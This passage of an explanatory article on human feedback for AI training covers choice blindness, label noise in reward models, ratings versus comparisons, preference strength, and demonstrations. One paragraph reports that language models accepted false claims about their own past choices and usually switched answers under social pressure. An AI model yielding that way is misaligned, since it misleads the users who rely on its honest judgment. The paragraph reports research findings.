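One worker chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

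AI raters classified the justifications by the answer whose content they matched, with a manual check.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the answer shown after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 cases in the third row show that people can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made. A written justification is therefore weak evidence of why an annotator chose an answer, or even of whether they preferred it.

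The experiment does not show that the first choices were arbitrary. Nobody had to choose again, and Wu leaves retests to future work. Of the 111 justifications that matched one particular answer, 69 matched the original choice, although the other answer was on the screen. Some of these workers may have remembered what they liked. Others may have noticed the swap without reporting it, since nine workers who reported no swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

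Ordinary annotation has no error equivalent to the swaps. A platform records the choice before anyone asks for a reason, so the original label stays correct even if the annotator later defends the opposite one. Labels are more at risk when annotators review their own work. Earlier studies found that people who had defended a swapped choice of face or political position later shifted towards it, so a retest should hide earlier answers.

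Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025, telling each that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Much of the resistance came from models rereading their earlier reasoning. When the conversation omitted that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure was more effective than the false claim, and the typical model switched 91% of the time when the experimenter called the other answer much better.

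### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu reversed some of the 160,800 training comparisons in the same dataset to see how unstable labels would affect training. He trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested both on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. He measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher (accuracy) and how much higher it scored that answer on average (reward margin).

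The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy barely moved.

| Labels reversed | Drop in accuracy, smaller model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Random labelling errors make a Bradley-Terry model less confident, but they don't reverse its preferences as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose 90% of labels favour answer A over answer B. If 30% of labels flip at random, the share favouring A falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Most labels still favour A, so a model with enough data ranks the pair correctly, but the gap in scores that fits these labels falls from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. If half the labels flip, they no longer carry any information about which answer people prefer.

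A shrinking margin is thus partly an appropriate response to worse evidence. For a close pair, random flips at a rate f also multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2f)², which is 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%. This matters less for a dataset of 160,800 comparisons than for a small one. The flips were added to data that already contained errors, so 16% is not the total error rate that the smaller model withstood.

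Errors that follow a pattern do more harm. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wu takes this as a warning because people are least certain about close pairs. But an annotator who guesses would reverse only about half of those labels, so the experiment is a better model of a shared bias on close pairs than of uncertainty.

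Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the label error rate increased, and disappeared at an error rate of 50%. Every model trained on corrupted labels still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

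### Do people repeat comparisons more reliably than ratings?

No study seems to have retested the same annotators on chatbot answers using several feedback formats. The closest evidence comes from studies of machine translation and of how people value states of health, and it conflicts.

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had more than 100 people judge the translation systems of the time. Judges scored fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survived) from 1 to 5, and ranked both whole sentences and short phrases within them. They judged a tenth of the items twice. The researchers also converted the scores into orderings, which made them comparable with the rankings.

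| Format | Same person again (kappa) | Different people (kappa) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency scores, as orderings | 0.535 | 0.281 | 0.254 |
| Adequacy scores, as orderings | 0.544 | 0.307 | 0.237 |
| Ranking of sentences | 0.623 | 0.373 | 0.250 |
| Ranking of phrases | 0.738 | 0.540 | 0.198 |

People repeated their rankings of sentences more reliably than their scores. They saw up to five translations together in every format, so seeing the options side by side doesn't explain the advantage. The last column, a rough measure of lasting differences between people, hardly changes between scoring and ranking sentences, so ranking apparently reduced noise but not those differences. People repeated their judgments of phrases most reliably, but the phrases had at most 15 words, which makes them easier to judge.

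Later work on translation was less encouraging. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) noted that judges who saw the same pair of translations twice had low agreement with themselves.

In health research, *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* (Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues, 2011) found the opposite order. Its 81 participants judged descriptions of complicated pregnancies by marking a scale from 0 to 100, stating how much of the mother's life they would give up for full health, and choosing between two descriptions. On a retest 3 to 16 days later, the intraclass correlation was 0.69 for the scale and 0.46 for the trade-off, and kappa for the choices was 0.25.

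The retest correlation of 0.69 for ratings and the kappa of 0.25 for choices are not directly comparable. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 implies a kappa of about 0.48 for choices between randomly paired descriptions, so the difference in statistics accounts for roughly half the gap. The pairs may also have been closer in score than random ones, and each person repeated only four ratings and at most five choices. Participants had called the choices easy, so perceived ease is a poor guide to consistency.

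Ranking was more reliable in a larger health study. In *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states*, 211 people ranked health states and made time trade-offs on two occasions. The median intraclass correlation was 0.93 for direct rankings and 0.84 for rankings derived from the trade-offs. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, people repeated a choice between death and the worst health state 82.7% of the time, but the numbers that placed one relative to the other had an intraclass correlation of only 0.12. Both studies compared ranking with numerical questions that are harder than scoring an answer out of 7.

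### A study that could settle it

In *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011) proposed comparisons as a more stable way for websites to learn what users like. To test that idea on chatbot answers, researchers could have 100 annotators judge the same 30 randomly chosen pairs of answers in four sessions, two weeks apart. The sessions would alternate between ratings and comparisons, so each annotator would repeat each format after four weeks. Half the annotators would start with ratings and half with comparisons. Both formats would allow ties, and the researchers would convert the ratings into choices.

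The second round should swap the positions of the answers. Experts in the painting study by Zhao and colleagues chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. If the labels were assigned at random, this suggests that the experts tended to favour one position, which would look like a stable preference if the retest kept the same order.

This design would yield 3,000 repeated judgments per format. Detecting a difference between 70% and 75% self-agreement takes about 1,250 repeated judgments per format if they are independent. In practice it takes more, because one person's judgments resemble each other. The three-day retest had only 75 comparisons, far too few to detect a difference of that size.

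The same data would also show whether ratings and comparisons measure the same preference, which Bansal and colleagues could not establish. Suppose the retest kappa is 0.60 for ratings and 0.70 for comparisons. If both formats measure the same preference, the kappa between them should be about √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.65. A clearly lower value would mean that the format changes what people prefer. Adding some answers with planted errors would show whether the judgments people repeat are also correct.

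## Is it worth asking how much better one answer is?

Even a perfectly repeatable comparison can omit how much the choice matters. Suppose a chatbot's new answer about ibuprofen drops a false claim about blood pressure, and its new birthday message fixes a spelling mistake. Annotators will prefer the new version both times, and each preference will count as one win in the data.

Knowing how much better one answer is matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models. Model A fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. Model B improves the answers to two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2 units. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A brings 250 times as much total benefit.

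### Why comparisons cannot settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method can always find the best available model if its only data are comparisons between answers to the same prompt, no matter how many comparisons it has.

Suppose only two models are available, and they differ on two prompts. One gives the better medical answer, and the other writes the better birthday message. Ana and Ben agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but Ana cares more about the medical question and Ben about the message, so they want different models. Because they agree on every pair, they supply identical data, and a training method would return the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

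The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often comparisons lead to the wrong model. If one model could give the best answer to every prompt, there would be no trade-offs between prompts. To see whether such trade-offs arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. The average improved, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than they started. Some of those declines may reflect ordinary training noise instead of unavoidable trade-offs.

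Majority votes also ignore how much each person gains. Suppose six users each gain 1 unit from answer A and nothing from B, while four each gain 3 units from B and nothing from A. A wins the vote, but the average benefit is 0.6 units for A and 1.2 for B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best possible average benefit by the average achieved, which gives 2 here. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), ordinary reward learning chooses the answer with the highest average win rate if there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

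The theorem does not cover comparisons between improvements. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, even when they concern different prompts. Ana and Ben could answer "Does the medical fix matter more than the spelling fix?" without giving numbers, and their answers would separate them. In the paper's main experiment, one version of this method predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points better than the nearest alternative. But the answers were derived from scores that language models had given, so the result doesn't show that people can answer such questions reliably. A person would also have to read four texts to answer each question, which yields only one bit of information.

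### What win rates can and cannot show

Reward models assign numerical scores, but the Bradley-Terry model infers these scores from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so the observed win rate for those pairs is always 0% or 100%. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs.

Repeated comparisons would still not measure importance. Almost everyone will choose the safe medical answer, and almost everyone will choose the correctly spelled message, so the model gives both improvements a similarly large gap. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, show a related ambiguity by letting the noise in people's choices vary from prompt to prompt:

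P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / noise))

If the quality gap between two answers and the noise in raters' judgments both double, the probability that a rater picks the better answer stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether the difference is large or just easy to see.

### Asking what the better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators for their willingness to pay, a standard measure in economics. An annotator picks the better answer and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Training then fits the gap between the two answers' scores to the stated amount.

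Five annotators, some undergraduates and some hired online, made more than 25,000 judgments. They reported that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per item, though nobody seems to have timed them. For some judgments, the unit was a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

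Two examples suggest that the payment amounts have some meaning. An annotator valued a proper explanation of data structures 6.34 higher than an answer containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The better of two adequate definitions of "nuclear family" received 0.13. A model trained on the amounts also predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, so the amounts are not pure noise. The first model should have some advantage, though, because it was trained to predict amounts.

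Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This argument is weak because the model's logistic curve describes the noise in a single comparison, not how gaps vary across a dataset.

### Better selection, weaker training results

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the model that annotators preferred | 83.3% | 90.3% |
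| Favoured the better answer, held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

*All figures are from Whitfill and Slocum. The first row comes from a small selection task and the others from training a language model with 7 billion parameters.*

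The selection task is the best evidence for payments. Two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to judge each model as a whole. Over 401 trials, the payment-based method picked the preferred model 7 percentage points more often than the choice-based method. The whole advantage comes from the 48 trials in which the methods disagreed. Payments gave an acceptable result in 44 of these and choices in 16, counting both as right when the annotator was indifferent.

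The payments and the overall verdicts came from the same pool of annotators, so the task mainly tests whether people's payments agree with their other judgments. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

Training on the real data gave weaker results. Both models were close to guessing on held-out pairs. The payment-trained model did better on the pairs that annotators valued most and worse on style, as intended, but the researchers give no margins of error. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, its win rate was 55% higher than the other model's in relative terms, but it still lost about 94% of the time. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

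The results also depend heavily on a training setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Across three values of this setting, the model trained on payments had accuracies of 65.0%, 51.6% and 34.0% on held-out pairs, and the model trained on choices had 50.0%, 51.1% and 34.0%. The model trained on payments never did worse, but its advantage is hard to rely on because it ranged from 15 points to nothing.

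In a larger experiment, the model trained on strengths earned 50% higher average reward than the model trained on choices, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that strength labels would be worth having even if a team could collect only a tenth as many. But an existing reward model supplied these labels, so every gap was exact. The experiment therefore shows how useful perfect strength labels would be, but doesn't test whether people can provide them.

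### Are stated payments valid?

The annotators did not pay anything, and people often state higher amounts than they would really spend, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier studies as evidence that stated and real payments are not very different. If someone doubles every amount, dividing that person's amounts by their standard deviation removes the exaggeration. The division does not correct for someone who exaggerates more on some topics, for example by tripling the value of medical accuracy because caring about it seems responsible.

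Income is a further problem, since 5 dollars means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Rescaling removes this difference if it is constant, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. Like standardising ratings, it can also mislead if some annotators receive more serious prompts than others. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that every dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent, which becomes less plausible as the amounts grow.

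Payments may also measure the wrong person's benefit. Annotators were asked how much they themselves would spend, but a developer may care more about harm to users. For example, an annotator with normal blood pressure has little reason to pay for a warning about ibuprofen, even though the warning could protect the user who asked.

Little is known about how reliable ratings of the degree of preference are, because only one person judged each item in the training data. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time, which is similar to the usual rate of agreement on which answer is better. The researchers do not say whether this figure includes agreement on the degree of preference.

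### Using "slightly" and "much" in training

Graded comparisons are a simpler way to measure how strongly annotators prefer one answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators chose whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw judgments and rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying judgments and items with no clear preference.

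The researchers trained reward models on the same 6,766 pairs in three ways. In the formulas below, m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

| Use of strength | Training minimises | RewardBench score | Score when starting from a rating-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −log σ(gap) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| As a margin | −log σ(gap − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
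| As a weight | −m log σ(gap) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A margin trains the model to separate strongly preferred answers by a larger distance, which assumes that "much better" stands for a particular number of points. A weight just gives strong preferences more influence on training, as if they appeared several times in the data. Weighting raised scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 1.0 to 1.2 points. With 2,985 test items, each score has a margin of error of about a point, so this is modest evidence that weighting helps.

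Strength labels may add little if a team already has ratings for each answer. The same annotators had scored both answers for helpfulness before comparing them, and the difference between those scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference.

Developers have not settled on how to use ratings of how much better one answer is. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta used margins based on these ratings for its Llama 2 models but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward modeling still lacks a principled way to use such ratings.

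Khorasani and colleagues ran one of the most recent tests, using human strength labels from HelpSteer3. They trained models with simple margins and used a reward model to compare them with plain DPO on 800 prompts. The models trained with margins won 50.6% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 54.8% at 8 billion, and only the result for the larger model was distinguishable from chance. Their full method won 65.3% of the time for the larger model, but it also corrected for length and estimated a noise level for each prompt. SimPO, which corrects for length but doesn't use strength labels, won 58.9%. Simple margins therefore seem to matter less than other training choices.

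They also checked whether strong preferences predict what another annotator will choose. When the other annotators all favoured one answer, a held-out annotator agreed 96.4% of the time if the others' preferences were weak and 100% of the time if they were moderate or strong. The 100% agreement may come from filtering. If HelpSteer3 dropped pairs whose judgments spanned more than two points, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did, no remaining pair could have two annotators who chose "better" (2 points) and a third who preferred the other answer (−1 or lower).

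Agreement between annotators may be a better measure of strength than what each person reports. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset with four judgments per pair. Adding the stated strength ("slight" or "clear") improved a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement instead improved it by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving does not cover the cost of collecting four judgments instead of one, so the method makes sense mainly for teams that already collect several. Agreement, like a win rate, also shows only how clear a preference is, so it would not separate the medical error from the spelling mistake.

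### Do ties help?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did not offer a tie as an option, because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. After averaging, 22% of the items still had no overall preference, and they left those items out of training.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for keeping ties. They turn each grade into a probability, such as 50% for a tie and 60% for "slightly better", and train the reward model to predict it. Their main assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd, is that these probabilities average out to the true share of people who prefer the answer. Under this assumption, they prove that finer grades reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise, which gives a stronger guarantee of its accuracy on new data.

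Suppose people must choose between two answers, and 60% choose A. If a vote for A is labeled 1 and a vote for the other answer 0, the labels average 0.6 and have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If instead 80% call it a tie (0.5) and 20% call A better (1), the average is still 0.6 but the variance is only 0.04, so the learner gets the same average label with a sixth of the noise.

The assumption can fail because how strongly people prefer an answer is different from how many people prefer it. Suppose everyone finds the correctly spelled message slightly better. Then 100% of people prefer it, but the labels average 60%, which is a bad estimate of how people would vote. The average may be a better measure of how much the spelling matters, since it gives the fix a small gap in score, but the theorem does not cover this use.

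In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer grades and a certain proportion of ties each produced better reward models. A reward model generated the labels, so the experiments do not test whether human grades meet the assumption. Allowing ties is still reasonable, because forced choices between equally good answers add noise, as forced rankings do. The main risk is that annotators will use the tie button to avoid work.

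### A slider for robots

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave people a slider to show how much they preferred one robot movement over another. The alternative was to choose one of the two movements or "about equal". The robot had to bring a customer a drink, and people could care about the drink, the speed and height of the movement, and whether it passed over a hot pan.

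The researchers assumed that people move the slider in proportion to the gap in quality, up to the end of the slider, with some random error. In a driving simulation, the slider raised the match between the learned and true preferences from 0.77 to 0.86 after 20 questions, where 1 is perfect. That simulation used an error of 0.1 on a slider running from −1 to 1, but pilot tests with three people suggested an error of 0.35. In a simulation with an error of 0.3, the slider still improved the match, but its advantage in predicting people's answers almost disappeared.

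In two studies with 18 and 14 people, ten slider answers predicted a person's later answers much better than ten choices did. This held even when the later questions included both formats, so the advantage was not only due to testing with sliders. But people were about equally satisfied with the movements the robot learned. Average ratings were 3.6 for the slider and 3.9 for choices when the questions were random, and 4.5 and 4.2 when the robot selected informative ones. Neither difference was significant. People also found the slider harder to use (3.8 against 4.5 for ease in the first study) and no more expressive. Ten questions in either format may have been enough to find a good movement, leaving no room for the slider's extra information to improve it.

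### Response time as a free measure

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and software can record the time without asking anything. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option. In a simple version with preference strength v,

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

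average decision time = tanh(v) / v

where a time of 1 is the average for two equally good options. Doubling v from 3 to 6 raises the chance from 99.8% to 99.999%, a change that would take thousands of judgments to detect, but it halves the decision time. This explains why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add information when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that they also made learning more efficient on image preferences.

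Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers because annotators spend most of the time reading. Some people are also slower than others, so Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times only within the same annotator. In simulations, their method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. On real judgments of chatbot answers, response time did not help, possibly because annotators were also filling in reasons and categories during the timed period. A quick answer can also mean carelessness, as it may have for the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study.

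### When the extra information outweighs the noise

Suppose the true gaps between answers have variance V across a dataset, and annotators' reports of those gaps contain random errors with variance N. Ignoring how large the gaps are means treating every gap as average, which gives a mean squared error of V. Taking the reports at face value gives an error of N, so it helps only if N is smaller than V, or equivalently, if the reports' reliability, V/(V + N), is above 0.5.

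A team can do better by pulling each report towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. The squared error is then V × (1 − reliability), which is never larger than the error from ignoring strength.

| Reliability of strength reports | Error if ignored | Error at face value | Error after pulling towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
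| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

*Errors are relative to V.*

Noisy strength reports can therefore do harm when training treats them as exact, as methods that use margins or fitted payments do. Averaging also helps. For example, three reports that each have a reliability of 0.3 have a combined reliability of 0.56. Neither step removes a bias that raters share, such as exaggerating the value of whatever sounds responsible. Differences in how widely people spread their answers also add to N.

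If stating an amount takes 6% to 10% longer, a team with a fixed budget collects only 6% to 9% fewer comparisons. The team gains most from the amounts when V is large, as in a dataset that mixes medical advice with birthday messages. If all the prompts have similar stakes, knowing the strength of each preference adds little. Picking the best of several known answers to one prompt requires only their order.

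Ranking answers is not enough when one approach is usually slightly better but occasionally does great harm. Suppose one chatbot answers dosage questions from memory and another checks a reference. In 95% of cases the first is slightly more convenient, a gain of 1 unit, but in the other 5% it gives a dangerous dose, a loss of 100 units. It would win 95% of comparisons but leave users about 4 units worse off on average.

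## What do demonstrations and corrections reveal, and how far can they be trusted?

Ratings, comparisons and rankings only cover outputs that already exist. If every chatbot answer about ibuprofen leaves out the warning about blood-pressure tablets, the warning will be missing from the data even if annotators rank the answers perfectly. An annotator who writes or edits an answer can add it. But a learner has to infer preferences from these demonstrations and corrections, and it can infer the wrong ones even when the answers are good.

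### Why agreement statistics do not fit

Suppose two pharmacists each answer the ibuprofen question, one starting with the safer alternative and the other with the interaction. Both answers are correct, but they have no sentence in common, so exact agreement is 0%. Kappa doesn't help, because calculating chance agreement requires a fixed list of labels, and nobody can list every possible answer. Text similarity doesn't help either, since adding the word "not" can reverse the advice while barely changing the text. Retests have the same problem, because a pharmacist may word her answer differently next month without having changed her mind.

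Researchers can still measure reliability indirectly. Other annotators can score the written answers without knowing who wrote them, which shows whether some writers are consistently better than others. Researchers can also adapt split-half reliability by training a separate reward model on each half of the demonstrations, then correlating the two models' scores for the same new answers. A high correlation means the two halves imply similar preferences.

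The most direct test of whether corrections are valid is to show people the original and edited versions, unlabeled and in random order, and count how often they prefer the edit.

### One formula for every form of feedback

Demonstrations and corrections become comparable with choices if we ask what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every form of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, in which people choose better options more often:

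P(person chooses c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (sum of e^(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set)

Here r is the reward, or how good an option is by the person's own standards, and β measures how consistently the person picks good options. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. When β is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model for two options and the first step of the Plackett-Luce model for more than two.

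The forms differ in the set of options.

| Form | Set of options | In the ibuprofen example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on the screen | Answers A and B |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have produced | Every answer the annotator could have written |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | Every possible edit of answer B |
| Correction, simpler version | The original and the changed output | Answer B and the edited B |

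Some options must be converted into a way of doing the task before they can have a reward. For a push on a robot's arm, Jeon and colleagues do this by bending the robot's planned path smoothly through the point to which the person moved the arm.

A choice from a larger set of options conveys more information. Picking one of a thousand equally likely options conveys about ten bits, compared with at most one for a two-way choice. But researchers know the options in a comparison because they present both outputs, whereas they have to assume what options a demonstrator was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the learner infer the wrong reward.

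Suppose an annotator writes an ibuprofen answer without the warning. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the annotator valuing the warning at 2 units and at zero. If β is 1, a person who values it would leave it out 12% of the time, and a person who doesn't care would leave it out half the time. The learner therefore lowers the probability that the warning matters to the annotator from 50% to 19%. But if the annotator had never heard of the interaction, an answer with the warning was not one of their options, so its absence is not evidence of what they want.

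### What people can recognise but not produce

Many people can recognise a good speech without being able to write one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives some evidence of this gap, because annotators preferred summaries from a model trained on comparisons over human-written reference summaries. The test is imperfect, since the references came from Reddit users summarising their own posts, not from the annotators who judged them.

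Imitation alone does not train a model to outperform the people who wrote its examples. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, also known as *Show, Don't Tell*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) developed a way to turn a few demonstrations into many comparisons. They proved that a model trained this way can surpass the demonstrator if the demonstrator leaves enough room for improvement and the trained model gets close enough to the best possible model.

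The model first trains briefly on the demonstrations. It then writes new answers to the same prompts, and the method assumes that each demonstration is better than any of these answers. With seven demonstrations and ten answers to each prompt, this gives 70 comparisons without more human work. The model trains on the comparisons and writes new answers, and the process repeats. A small share of the comparisons pair answers from different rounds, on the assumption that later answers are better than earlier ones.

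In a test of the method, 16 people each wrote two example emails for each of two tasks. They then compared emails that five systems had written for two new tasks, without knowing which system wrote which.

| System | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on comparisons built from the four emails | 68.8% |
| Small model trained to imitate the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
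| GPT-4 with instructions that the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

The same people wrote the examples and judged the results, so this tests validity. Four emails evidently contained a lot of information about what their writer would later prefer. Each share is based on 128 comparisons and has a margin of error of up to nine points, so the middle three systems are hard to tell apart. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft and often changed nearly half of it, so some of these demonstrations were in fact heavy corrections.

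The method assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's answer. This is reasonable for personal style, where the writer sets the standard, but much less safe for medical advice or code, where a strong model may write a better answer than the annotator. When that happens, the method adds a comparison that labels the worse answer as preferred.

The same number of demonstrations can also be far more useful from one writer than from another. In a second test, the researchers trained models on seven emails or blog posts by each of ten authors, and GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded most like the author. Models trained by plain imitation won between 18% and 86% of their comparisons, depending on the author, and those trained on the constructed comparisons won between 58% and 82%. These win rates measure resemblance to the author, not quality. Additional demonstrations brought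 diminishing returns. Going from one to three improved the results by 11.9%, and going from one to seven improved them by 15.4%.

One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of outputs from the original model. Training on the 500 comparisons worked less well than training on the four demonstrations, because the original model's outputs were so unlike what the researcher wanted that choosing between them taught the model little. Even 500 pairs from a model already trained on the demonstrations were not enough. This example shows what demonstrations can add, but it covers only one person and 20 test pairs.

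### Drivers who do not want a car that drives like them

Even people who do something well may not want a machine to do it their way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. In a later session, the students sat as passengers while the simulator drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that nobody would recognise their own drive.

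Participants rated each driving style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own. The researchers also scored how defensively each person actually drove, using measures such as distance to the car in front and speed through turns.

On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They usually preferred the style they believed was theirs, but that belief had little to do with how they had driven. A car that learned from their demonstrations would therefore have learned a style they did not want, and they could not easily have demonstrated the style they preferred.

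The sample is small and young, and participants drove only in a simulator, where a crash has no consequences. A person who is happy to follow closely with a foot on the brake may want more distance when someone else controls the car, so the demonstrations are a poor record of what people want as passengers, even if they accurately record what people want as drivers. Similarly, an annotator may write long answers because the guidelines reward thoroughness but prefer short ones as a user.

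Survey evidence seems more mixed. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *What driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars*, researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 volunteers about their driving habits and concluded that self-driving cars should generally behave like less aggressive human drivers. But according to Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, volunteers who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving. The volunteers described their driving themselves. If people misjudge their own style, as Basu and colleagues found, a survey like this can only show that they want a car that drives the way they think they drive.

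### Correcting a robot by pushing it

Corrections take less effort than demonstrations, because most of the work is already done. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee and someone pushes its arm down towards the table. Many control systems treat the push as a disturbance, and the robot returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence of what the person wants. Their paper includes studies that Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2017 and 2018.

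Their robot models the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and tilt, minus a penalty for human effort. After a push, it computes the path the push implies and compares that path's features with those of its own plan. It then adjusts the weights to favour the corrected path and replans the rest of the task. Because it learns a reward and not just a new path, it will also carry the mug closer to a second table, where nobody has corrected it.

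When people physically correct a robot, they usually change more than they mean to. An arm with seven joints is hard to push in just one way, so someone who lowers the mug may also tilt it. A robot that learns from every part of the push will infer that the person wants the mug lower but also, wrongly, that they don't mind if the coffee spills.

Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by having the robot update only the feature that best matches each push. In their first user study, people taught a real robot arm during the task and preferred it to one that did not learn. A second study compared learning from the whole push with learning about one feature at a time. But if a person wants to change both the height and the speed, the one-feature robot learns only one of them from the first push and needs another push to learn the other.

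Corrections can also depend on one another. A person who wants the mug lower and further from a laptop may fix the height first and the distance a moment later. A robot that interprets the first push on its own may take it as approval of the path over the laptop. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li and Canberk (2021) had the robot interpret the corrections so far as a sequence, allowing that people might give up an immediate improvement for a better result later. In remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their goals better this way than when the robot learned from each push separately or only from the final path.

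### Three ways to learn from an edited draft

When people use chatbots to write emails or code, they edit the drafts for their own purposes, so developers get corrections without hiring anyone. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on these edits.

| Use of the edit | What training does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| As a target | Imitates the edited version | The user fixed only part of the draft |
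| As a preference | Makes the edited version more likely than the draft | The change was not an improvement |
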